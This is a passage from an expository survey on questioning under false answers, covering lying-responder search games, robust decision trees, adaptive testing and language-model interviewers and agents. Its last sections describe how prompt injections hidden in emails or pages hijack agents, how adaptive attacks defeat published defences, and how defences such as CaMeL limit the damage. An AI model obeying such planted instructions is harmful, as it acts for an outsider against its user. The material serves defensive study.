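A candidate that fits every answer so far counts j + 1 times because the lie could still come at any of the j remaining questions or never. A candidate that contradicts one answer counts once, since every remaining answer would have to be true.

For any question, the weights of the two states that "yes" and "no" lead to add up to the current weight. The questioner tries to split the weight evenly so that it never exceeds 2^j.

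For a million numbers, the strategy runs as follows:

1. Write each number as 20 binary digits and ask about each digit in turn. One candidate now fits all the answers, and 20 others each contradict one. With five questions left, the weight is 6 + 20 = 26, below the limit of 32.
2. Ask whether the number is in a group made up of the fitting candidate and 11 of the others.
3. If the answer is "no", the 11 others in the group drop out, and the fitting candidate joins the nine outside it with one contradiction each. Whichever of these ten is correct, the responder has used up the lie, so four ordinary questions are enough.
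4. If the answer is "yes", the nine outside the group drop out. The weight is 5 + 11 = 16, exactly the limit for four questions, and the questioner repeats step 2 with a smaller group.

When up to k answers may be false, the questioner likewise counts how many candidates have been contradicted 0, 1, …, k times. AdaptiveFS is trained only on true answers and does not track these counts.

### Random errors and one-sided lies

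A mistake differs from a lie because nobody chooses where it falls. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, study searches in which each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. For large n, the number of questions is then close to

$$\frac{\log_2 n}{1-H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Errors destroy a share H(p) of each answer's information, where p is the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, an answer still carries 0.71 bits, and finding one number among a million takes about 28 questions. At 10%, it takes about 38. Reaching high confidence takes some more questions, and a small chance of a wrong result always remains. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound with the same leading term, so a better strategy could gain little.

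When answers may be false, an answer that contradicts a candidate lowers its probability but doesn't eliminate it. At a 5% error rate, each answer multiplies the weight of the candidates it agrees with by 0.95 and the weight of the rest by 0.05. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) credits Horstein with the strategy of asking the question that divides the total probability in half.

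A strategy built for a fixed number of lies can do badly against random errors, because longer interviews tend to contain more of them. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being false, the chance of at most one false answer is 94% over eight questions but only 64% over 25.

People who hide an illness usually lie in one direction. They deny symptoms they have but don't invent symptoms they lack. Deppe, Lebedev and colleagues (2020), in *Coding with Noiseless Feedback over the Z-channel*, describe this as the half-lie game, in which the responder may lie only when the true answer is "yes". Every "yes" is then reliable and immediately rules out all the candidates it contradicts. For a fixed number of lies t and a large number of questions q, the questioner can separate about

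$$\frac{2^{q+t}\,t!}{q^{t}}$$

cases. That is 2^t times as many as when lies can go both ways, which saves roughly one question per lie.

Choosing questions based on earlier answers helps most when there are many false denials. On a fixed form, the information per question falls to zero as the form grows if a quarter or more of the answers may be false denials. Deppe and colleagues construct adaptive strategies that keep gaining information at any share below 100%, though slowly. At 50%, their formula guarantees about 0.12 bits per question. For a small, fixed number of false denials, adapting the questions once may be enough. *Non-adaptive and two-stage coding over the Z-channel* (2022) cites a proof that using the earlier answers once is asymptotically as good as using them after every question. In practice, this would be a form with a standard first page and a second page of follow-ups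 chosen based on the first page's answers.

### Where a questionnaire breaks the rules

The game's strategies need questions that can divide the candidates in any way. Suppose a clinic wants to know four yes/no facts about a patient: whether they smoke, have diabetes, have trouble walking and were recently in hospital. Seven questions can identify which of the 16 possible combinations is true, even if one answer is a lie. Four of the questions ask for the facts directly. The other three each take a different group of three facts and ask whether an odd number of them apply. A clinic would not ask a patient these last three questions, and many honest patients would answer them incorrectly.

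When searching for a number with one lie allowed, questions such as "is x at most 50?" are not always enough to reach the lower bound on the number of questions, but questions about a single range, such as "is x between 30 and 50?", are (Cicalese and Rossi, 2017). *On the Multi-Interval Ulam-Rényi Game*, the same paper, also shows that with three lies, questions that combine at most four ranges are enough, apart from a finite number of exceptions.

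Guarding against false answers takes many more extra questions when each question can cover only a few candidates. Fraknói and colleagues study this case, which arises, for example, when a question singles out one rare disease. With 1,000 candidates and at most ten per question, their formulas give 103 questions if no answer is a lie and 203 if one may be. A responder who keeps answering "no" forces the questioner to rule out nearly every candidate twice. When the questioner can ask about any group of candidates, the figures are 10 and 14.

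A more serious failure is that people repeat the same false answer. The game counts each false answer as a separate lie, but a smoker who denies smoking will deny it again if the clinic asks a second time. A supplier that falsely claims to encrypt its backups will say so wherever the security questionnaire mentions backups. One false fact can therefore produce any number of false answers, and repeating the question does not protect the questioner.

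Repeating a question helps when errors are independent, as in laboratory measurements, but it helps less with a patient who has a reason to repeat a false answer. Li and Reidys (2019), in *On an enhancement of RNA probing data using Information Theory*, treat the search for an RNA molecule's folded shape as a version of the game. They ask whether the shape contains a particular pair of bases and infer each answer from chemical measurements, which have different error rates for "yes" and "no". Repeated queries cut these error rates sharply, and for sequences of 300 bases the method followed the right path to the correct group of shapes more than 90% of the time.

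The game also assumes that the questioner knows k and that exactly one candidate has the true answers. A clinic knows neither the number of lies nor the full set of possible patients, and two patients with identical answers can have different outcomes. But the clinic's task is easier in one respect. It needs only the right label, so a lie that makes one high-risk patient look like another does no harm.

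### Decision trees as fixed question plans

A decision tree is a question plan fixed in advance. Each node compares one field of the record with a threshold and sends the record left or right, and the leaf it reaches gives the label. A perturbation can do harm only if it moves the record to a leaf with a different label.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses a small set of points to show that a split that resists attack can be less accurate on unaltered data. The split that ordinary training prefers classifies 80% of the points correctly, but an attacker who can move every point within a small square can reduce this to zero. Another split classifies only 70% correctly, but no allowed change lowers that figure. The paper's algorithm chooses splits one at a time and takes the worst case into account for each.

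Choosing splits one at a time can miss the best tree. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, optimise the whole tree at once. They find every leaf that a training record could reach under the allowed changes and count an error if any of those leaves has the wrong label. A tree has few enough leaves to check them all, so the method needs no separate search for the attacker's best move, and a standard solver can minimise the errors.

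On eight datasets, with 30 minutes of training per tree, the average accuracy under attack ranged from 69.2% to 73.5% across eight methods. The best was a solver that started from a tree built by GROOT, a fast method that chooses splits one at a time. GROOT by itself reached at least 92% of the proven optimum on the training data in all but one case, where it reached about 87%. Optimality could be proven mostly for trees of depth 2, which apply only two tests to each record.

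Vos and Verwer also calculate a limit on how accurate any model can be under attack. If an attacker can turn two records with opposite labels into the same record, every model must misclassify at least one of them. Pairing off as many such records as possible therefore gives a minimum number of errors. On a blood-donation dataset with every field scaled from 0 to 1, the limit under an L-infinity budget of 0.1 was no better than always predicting the more common class. The same budget did not change the limit on a dataset about printing faults.

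The same argument applies to lies on a form. If two patients with opposite outcomes differ in at most two of their eight yes/no answers, they can submit identical forms by telling at most one lie each, and no classifier that sees only the form can be right about both. The published method would need some changes to train against such lies, because its budget sets a separate range for each field and can't limit how many answers are false.

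The drawbacks are less uniform for ensembles of decision trees that vote. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) trains trees against input changes weighted by their cost to an attacker. Measured by that cost, the best model was 10.6 times as robust as one trained ordinarily. Allowing larger changes during training generally lowered accuracy and raised false alarms.

Checking the finished model also takes compute. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, set the perturbation budget for each of six datasets at the size that made an ordinary random forest lose about 10% of its correct predictions. Forests trained with GROOT or a similar fast rule gave the best accuracy for their training time. Verifying each model's robustness required solving an optimisation problem for each record, and the time rose steeply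 with the depth and number of trees. Models from the methods that trained quickly and performed well typically took the longest to verify. A single tree at most eight yes/no questions deep is easier to check, because one false answer can lead a patient to at most eight other leaves.

### Early mistakes in adaptive tests

Computerised adaptive tests choose each question from the earlier answers, as AdaptiveFS does, but they measure an ability instead of predicting an outcome. In the Rasch model, a common basis for such tests, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

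$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

*Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) analyses Lord's procedure, which sets the difficulty of the next question equal to the current estimate of the person's ability, θ. The person then has about an even chance of answering correctly, which makes the answer as informative as possible. As the number of questions grows, the procedure becomes as precise as if θ had been known from the start.

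A short test can end before a student's score recovers from early mistakes. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) found that such mistakes could leave able students with considerably underestimated scores even after 45 questions. Lucky early guesses by weak students caused much less bias.

An able student struggles to recover from careless mistakes in an adaptive test because the mistakes sharply lower the estimated ability, and the easier questions that follow do little to correct it. Under the Rasch model, a student with ability 3 has a 0.7% chance of missing a question of difficulty −2, compared with 11.9% for a student with ability 0. One miss therefore favours the lower ability by 18 to 1, and two favour it by 317 to 1. If the test then offers questions of difficulty 0, the able student gets about 95% of them right, and each answer carries less than a fifth of the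 information of an answer to a well-matched question. A false answer in a medical interview similarly changes both the estimate and the questions that follow.

Many tests use a model that already allows for guessing, with a minimum chance c of a correct answer however weak the student is. The four-parameter model adds a maximum d below 1, so that even the best student sometimes slips:

$$P=c+\frac{d-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

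Here a measures how sharply the question distinguishes between abilities. *The Impact of Non-attempted and Dually-Attempted Items on Person Abilities* uses d as a proxy for carelessness. In the example above, with c = 0, a = 1 and d = 0.98, the miss favours the lower ability by only 5 to 1, and two misses favour it by 27 to 1.

Rulison and Loken tested the four-parameter logistic model, together with a weaker starting assumption about students' abilities, on able students who missed the first two questions. Both the bias and the typical error in the ability estimates fell, because the test returned to harder questions sooner. *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model* reports that Liao and colleagues obtained similar results in 2012. The model attracted little interest for about 25 years after Barton and Lord judged it unfavorably in 1981.

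This remedy suits careless mistakes better than lies. A maximum of 0.98 assumes that a very able student slips on about one question in 50, regardless of the question. Someone who deliberately fails selected questions makes more errors than that and places them where they matter most. Lowering d further would protect against more of these deliberate errors, but it would also give genuine mistakes less weight, so the test would need more questions to identify weak students.

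### Flagging answers that don't fit together

Person-fit statistics measure how unlikely someone's answers are under the model. A simple one counts Guttman errors, which *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* describes as pairs of questions where the person fails the easier one and passes the harder one. If a student misses the easiest of five questions, passes the next three and misses the hardest, the count is 3.

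Other statistics use the model's probabilities. Outfit averages the squared difference between each answer and its expected value, after dividing by the variance of that answer:

$$\text{outfit}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{(x_i-P_i)^2}{P_i(1-P_i)}$$

L is the number of questions, and xᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer to a question the person had a 99% chance of getting right adds 99 to the sum. Infit weights answers by how informative they are, so it is more sensitive to unexpected answers on questions near the person's level.

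*Child development with the D-score* applies both statistics to 16,538 sets of developmental milestones, using the customary threshold of 3.0. Infit flagged 43 sets (0.3%) and outfit flagged 446 (2.7%). Nobody knows how many of the flagged sets were wrong, because unusual answers can be true. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* gives the example of health surveys, where a patient may have severe problems in one area and few in others.

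Misfitting records also distort the model used to detect them, because that model is usually estimated from everyone's answers, including the aberrant ones. In *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, Braeken and van Laar (2025) instead fit a single model that treats ordinary and aberrant respondents as two groups. Response times offer further evidence, and the software described in *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* tests whether the answers or the times form an extreme pattern.

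Adaptive questioning weakens all of these checks. If every question has exactly an even chance of a correct answer, each answer adds 1 to the outfit sum whether it is right or wrong, so the average is always 1 and no pattern looks suspicious. Real tests still give some evidence of inconsistency because their early questions are badly matched to the final estimate. *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* found fewer aberrant patterns in a test that sent people along one of three routes than in a conventional test covering all levels of ability. The routes may have reduced careless answering, but better-matched questions could also have lowered the count by leaving less room for patterns to look aberrant.

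To get evidence of whether answers are false, a policy has to use some of its questions for checking. It can include a few whose answers it can already predict with confidence, because a false answer is easiest to notice on those.

### What redundancy is worth

Protecting a label from false answers can take only a few extra questions. Suppose one fact decides the label and the clinic can establish it with any of three separate questions, such as ones about diagnosis, medicines and check-ups. If the patient gives at most one false answer, the majority answer is right. To withstand k false answers, the clinic needs 2k + 1 such questions, so eight questions can withstand three false answers.

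With the rewards used earlier, 1 for a correct prediction and −0.02 for each question, the two extra questions carry a total penalty of 0.04. They are worth asking if more than 4% of patients would otherwise answer the single question falsely and receive the wrong label. A sequential policy can ask the third question only when the first two answers disagree, which lowers this threshold to about 2%.

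This calculation assumes that honest answers to the three questions always agree and that a liar falsifies only one. But someone can take a diabetes medicine for another condition, and such mismatches lead to more questions and errors for honest patients. The extra questions are also useless if a patient denies the diagnosis, the medicine and the check-ups. Redundant questions therefore protect well against slips and careless lies, but against a prepared liar the clinic would do better to check one pharmacy record.

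## Language models that question people or act over several steps

Questionnaire policies and adaptive tests choose from a fixed list of questions, whereas a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, can write its own. The model becomes a sequential policy when a program runs it in a loop. At each step, the program sends the model a text, carries out the action specified in the reply, and adds the result to the text for the next step.

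If the model interviews a patient, its actions are questions and a final diagnosis, and its observation is the conversation so far. If it works as an agent, its actions also include tool calls, such as opening a web page or sending an email, and its observation includes what the tools returned. Earlier text usually stays in the input, so a false statement or planted instruction that arrives at the third step is still there at the tenth.

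### What counts as plausible text

A simple rule can reject a loan record that lists 12 open accounts out of 10 total, but text has few rules of this kind. "I have never smoked" and "I smoke twenty a day" are both fluent, and either could come from a real patient. Spelling and grammar checks stop only crude attacks. The proofreading program that Dyrmishi and colleagues used caught most attacks that garbled letters but few that swapped synonyms.

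Measuring the distance between the original and altered text doesn't help much either. Removing "not" from "the pain does not spread to my arm" changes one word and could change the diagnosis, while a complete paraphrase can keep every fact the same.

Researchers therefore define the allowed changes by their meaning or by who could make them. For patient messages, they change the wording and try to keep the clinical facts fixed, so that the correct advice stays the same. For agents, they let the attacker write anything, but only where an outsider could write, such as in the body of an email.

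The first definition needs someone to judge whether a change preserved the facts. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of advice on how urgently patients need care, automates part of this judgment with a keyword filter. Before changing a patient's gender, it removes every case that mentions pregnancy, prostate cancer or similar terms, because the altered message could describe an impossible patient. The filter resembles a constraint set for tabular data, but it covers only changes of gender.

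### Asking instead of answering

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into interviews. One model plays the patient and answers by picking facts from the full record. A second model starts with the patient's age, gender and main complaint, and at each turn either asks a question or chooses a diagnosis or treatment from the exam's options.

On the larger of the two datasets, GPT-3.5 answered 55.8% of the questions correctly with the full record and 45.6% with only the opening facts. Giving it the option to ask for more information lowered its accuracy to 42.2%. The other models showed the same pattern, with an average relative drop of 11.3%, and in most cases they asked nothing.

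Asking questions lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy partly because the model collected useful facts but used them badly in dialogue form. When the researchers removed repeated questions from the conversations and rewrote the rest as a plain paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points and exceeded the model's score without asking questions. A questionnaire policy avoids this problem because it records each answer in its own slot.

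The best version added a separate step before each turn, in which the model explained what information was missing and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It answered only when the rating was high enough. With this version, GPT-3.5 reached 50.2%, which closes about half of the gap between its scores with the opening facts and with the full record.

The simulated patient in MediQ is not designed to give false answers, and 89.1% of its statements matched the record, so the benchmark tests how models handle missing information. It uses models from 2024, but newer ones have similar trouble. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gave fifteen models the same cases as complete records and as consultations, and the models were much less accurate in the consultations. Their accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns, although they kept asking relevant questions. In matched simulations, resident physicians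 used fewer turns and were nearly twice as accurate as the models.

Stopping too early is a large part of the problem. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) gave 11 models 1,035 cases, revealing one piece of each case per turn. More than 55% of the answers came within the first two turns. When models revised an answer later, they corrected a wrong one up to 10.6 times as often as they changed a right one to a wrong one, so waiting would have helped. Striking findings such as laboratory results triggered early answers even when the models were told to wait.

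All of those findings were true. A false finding would probably be worse, because it could end the interview early, as a persuasive lie can with a questionnaire policy.

### Altered wording and false beliefs

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a message changes the medical advice language models give. They took questions to a cancer clinic and posts from a Reddit forum, altered them in nine ways and sent them to four models, including GPT-4. They recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

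Models can give different advice when they receive the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted the change they saw when they re-ran the original message. The table gives the remaining change in advice about managing at home, in percentage points, and the share of cases in which the model wrongly moved towards home care. The last two columns give the change in diagnostic accuracy on a separate set of 1,333 exam-style cases.

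| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly moved to home care | Accuracy, written case | Accuracy, multi-turn interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic wording | 12.9 | 5.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | −8.7 | −9.1 |
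| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 | −7.7 | −7.2 |

Dramatic wording had the largest effect, and about half of the extra changes in advice were towards less care. Even if a more vivid description of pain is new clinical information that ought to change the advice, it should lead to more care.

Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points on written cases and 7.6 in multi-turn interviews, which doesn't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation amplifies these problems. Every change lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points, even changes as different as swapping gender and putting the text in capital letters, so something shared by all of the altered runs may have contributed.

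The researchers applied fixed edits and did not search for the most damaging wording, so the results measure how models respond to ordinary variation and underestimate what a determined patient could do. Someone who wants a sick note or a particular drug can reword the message and resend it until the advice changes.

Patients also misreport their history, and *MTDiag* (2026) lists errors of comprehension, recall and expression among the usual ways they do so. Two other 2026 studies tested how models respond to false or unsupported beliefs.

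*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models clinical findings over several turns, then added someone else's opinion without new evidence, and the models abandoned correct diagnoses. In another test, the opinion came from a written panel of five clinicians, and accuracy rose with the number who supported the right diagnosis, even when the majority view stayed the same. Giving weight to colleagues is reasonable, so models shouldn't ignore every opinion, but they are vulnerable because anyone who can type a message can claim that a specialist has already decided.

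*MedRedFlag* (2026) collected real patient questions that rest on a false assumption. Physicians examined ten GPT-5 responses that addressed the assumption, and in three the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. If a user asked about a diagnosis they had already settled on, such as lymphoma, the model discussed it without first asking about other symptoms, so the user's framing in effect determined the course of the interview.

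One way to handle doubtful answers is to let the model do something other than decide. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets models decide, ask for more evidence or defer the case, and compares their choices on the same evidence.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page, document or email so that an agent reading it will follow it as if it came from the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and tries to get round the developer's rules. Prompt injection is an attack on observations, but no distance budget limits how much the attacker can change them. The attacker can write any text, though usually in only one of the many places the agent reads.

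Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against the two kinds of attack. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, usually using a fixed list of known attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. One method works much like MoEvA2 on loan records. A language model proposes variations on a text, the program scores how close each comes to the attacker's goal, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Another method trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning.

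| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
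| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The tasks and base models differ, so these results can't be used to rank the defences.

These attackers had favorable conditions, including many attempts and, against the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. Human attackers did even better with less feedback. More than 500 people attacked the same kinds of system in an online competition. On a subset of scenarios, they collectively broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69%.

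The filters failed because the attacks were plausible. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notices stating that an extra step was necessary before the agent could finish the task. Such a notice could be genuine in another company. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block many harmless documents, and the filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

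### Training agents on attacks

MetaSecAlign failed much as adversarial retraining does on tabular data. Its developers generated the attacks before training, so the model learned to resist those particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when it generated new attacks during training.

The variety of attacks may matter more than their number. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

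The team then retrained the model on each collection and attacked it with three methods not used in training. In the worst case, attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. This gap could easily be due to chance, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the team's four set-ups.

The researchers attribute this to attack tools rewording a trick once they find one that works. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so changing capital letters can count as variety. KataGo's training had a similar gap, since learning to handle one shape of ring did not protect it against the next.

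The team's method, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, standard injection attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday office tasks. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 difficult tasks. Simple attacks had already beaten the undefended model on those tasks, so this rate overstates the risk on an average task.

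### One attempt and many

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time is a small risk to a user who encounters it once, but the risk grows if the attacker can keep trying or if thousands of agents read the same page. At a success rate of 0.2%, a page that 100,000 agents read would hijack about 200 of them.

An attack's success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from its success rate on one. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks got past Claude Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7% of the time on the first try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The model evidently resists almost every attack in some scenarios and fails quickly in others.

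An attack's success also depends on the environment in which the model operates. The news site VentureBeat, citing the developer's report on its tests of Opus 4.6 (the system card), reported that an attack on the model in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

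In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios that failed at least once. The safeguards in the first two settings are probes that inspect tool output and flag text that looks like an instruction. In the browser, the safeguards combine these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and the combination is called auto mode. All rows are for models that reason at length before acting.

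| Setting and attempts per scenario | Model | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 2.09%, 15 of 40 |
| Coding, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 5.11%, 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, 200 | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
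| Browser, 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 is much harder to attack than its predecessor, but how robust it appears depends on the measure. In coding without safeguards, about one attack attempt in 180 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Robustness in one setting is also a poor guide to robustness in another. Mythos 5, a related model, was about as robust as Opus 5 in coding, where 0.45% of attempts succeeded, but 29.7% succeeded in the browser.

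The coding attacker was weaker than a fully adaptive one, because Gray Swan's tool had learned its attacks on earlier models and then transferred them. Even against an attacker no stronger than this one, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. This result also depends on auto mode being on.

Anthropic also used a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. It contains 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran the comparison itself on a fixed collection of attacks, and the rivals' public services may have had extra safeguards.

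OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Filters and adversarial training both depend on recognising malicious text. The alternative is to assume that some will get through and to limit its effects.

CaMeL, a design for tool-using agents, splits the work between two models, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains:

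1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program that lists the steps and tool calls.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. It can't use tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks for a confidential report to be sent to the address in a colleague's email, and an attacker has planted an instruction in that email to delete the calendar. The planning model never reads the instruction, so the instruction can't add a step to the plan. The attacker may still trick the second model into returning the wrong address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source, and the policy can forbid sending a confidential file there.

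This protection resembles a certified bound without a distance budget, because it holds no matter how fluent the text is. It covers only actions that someone has written a policy for. A false sentence in a document can still end up in a summary, because writing the summary involves no tool call.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The loss should be largest where the next step depends on the untrusted text. For example, an agent can't plan in advance if the user asks it to work through a to-do list in an email.

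Filters can be more disruptive because they often withhold the whole document. Help Net Security reports that in one test on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time with PromptGuard. False alarms add to the disruption in tasks that need many documents, since they accumulate as they do over a questionnaire.

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily reduce task completion. Without an attack, the PIPETTE-trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks, compared with 61.86% before training. Those percentages match 63 and 60 of 97 tasks, so the gain is probably noise, but there is no sign of a loss. Anthropic's auto mode combines the two approaches, using probes to judge the incoming text and a classifier to judge the action that follows. Its injection results don't include the share of legitimate actions it blocks.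 Unlike a fixed rule, the classifier is a trained model, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past it.

Separating plans from untrusted text works better for agents than for medical interviewers. An interviewer has to base its next question on the patient's answers, and the main harm, a wrong diagnosis, can happen without a forbidden tool call. A clinic can still restrict the last step, for example by requiring a clinician to approve any advice to stay at home.
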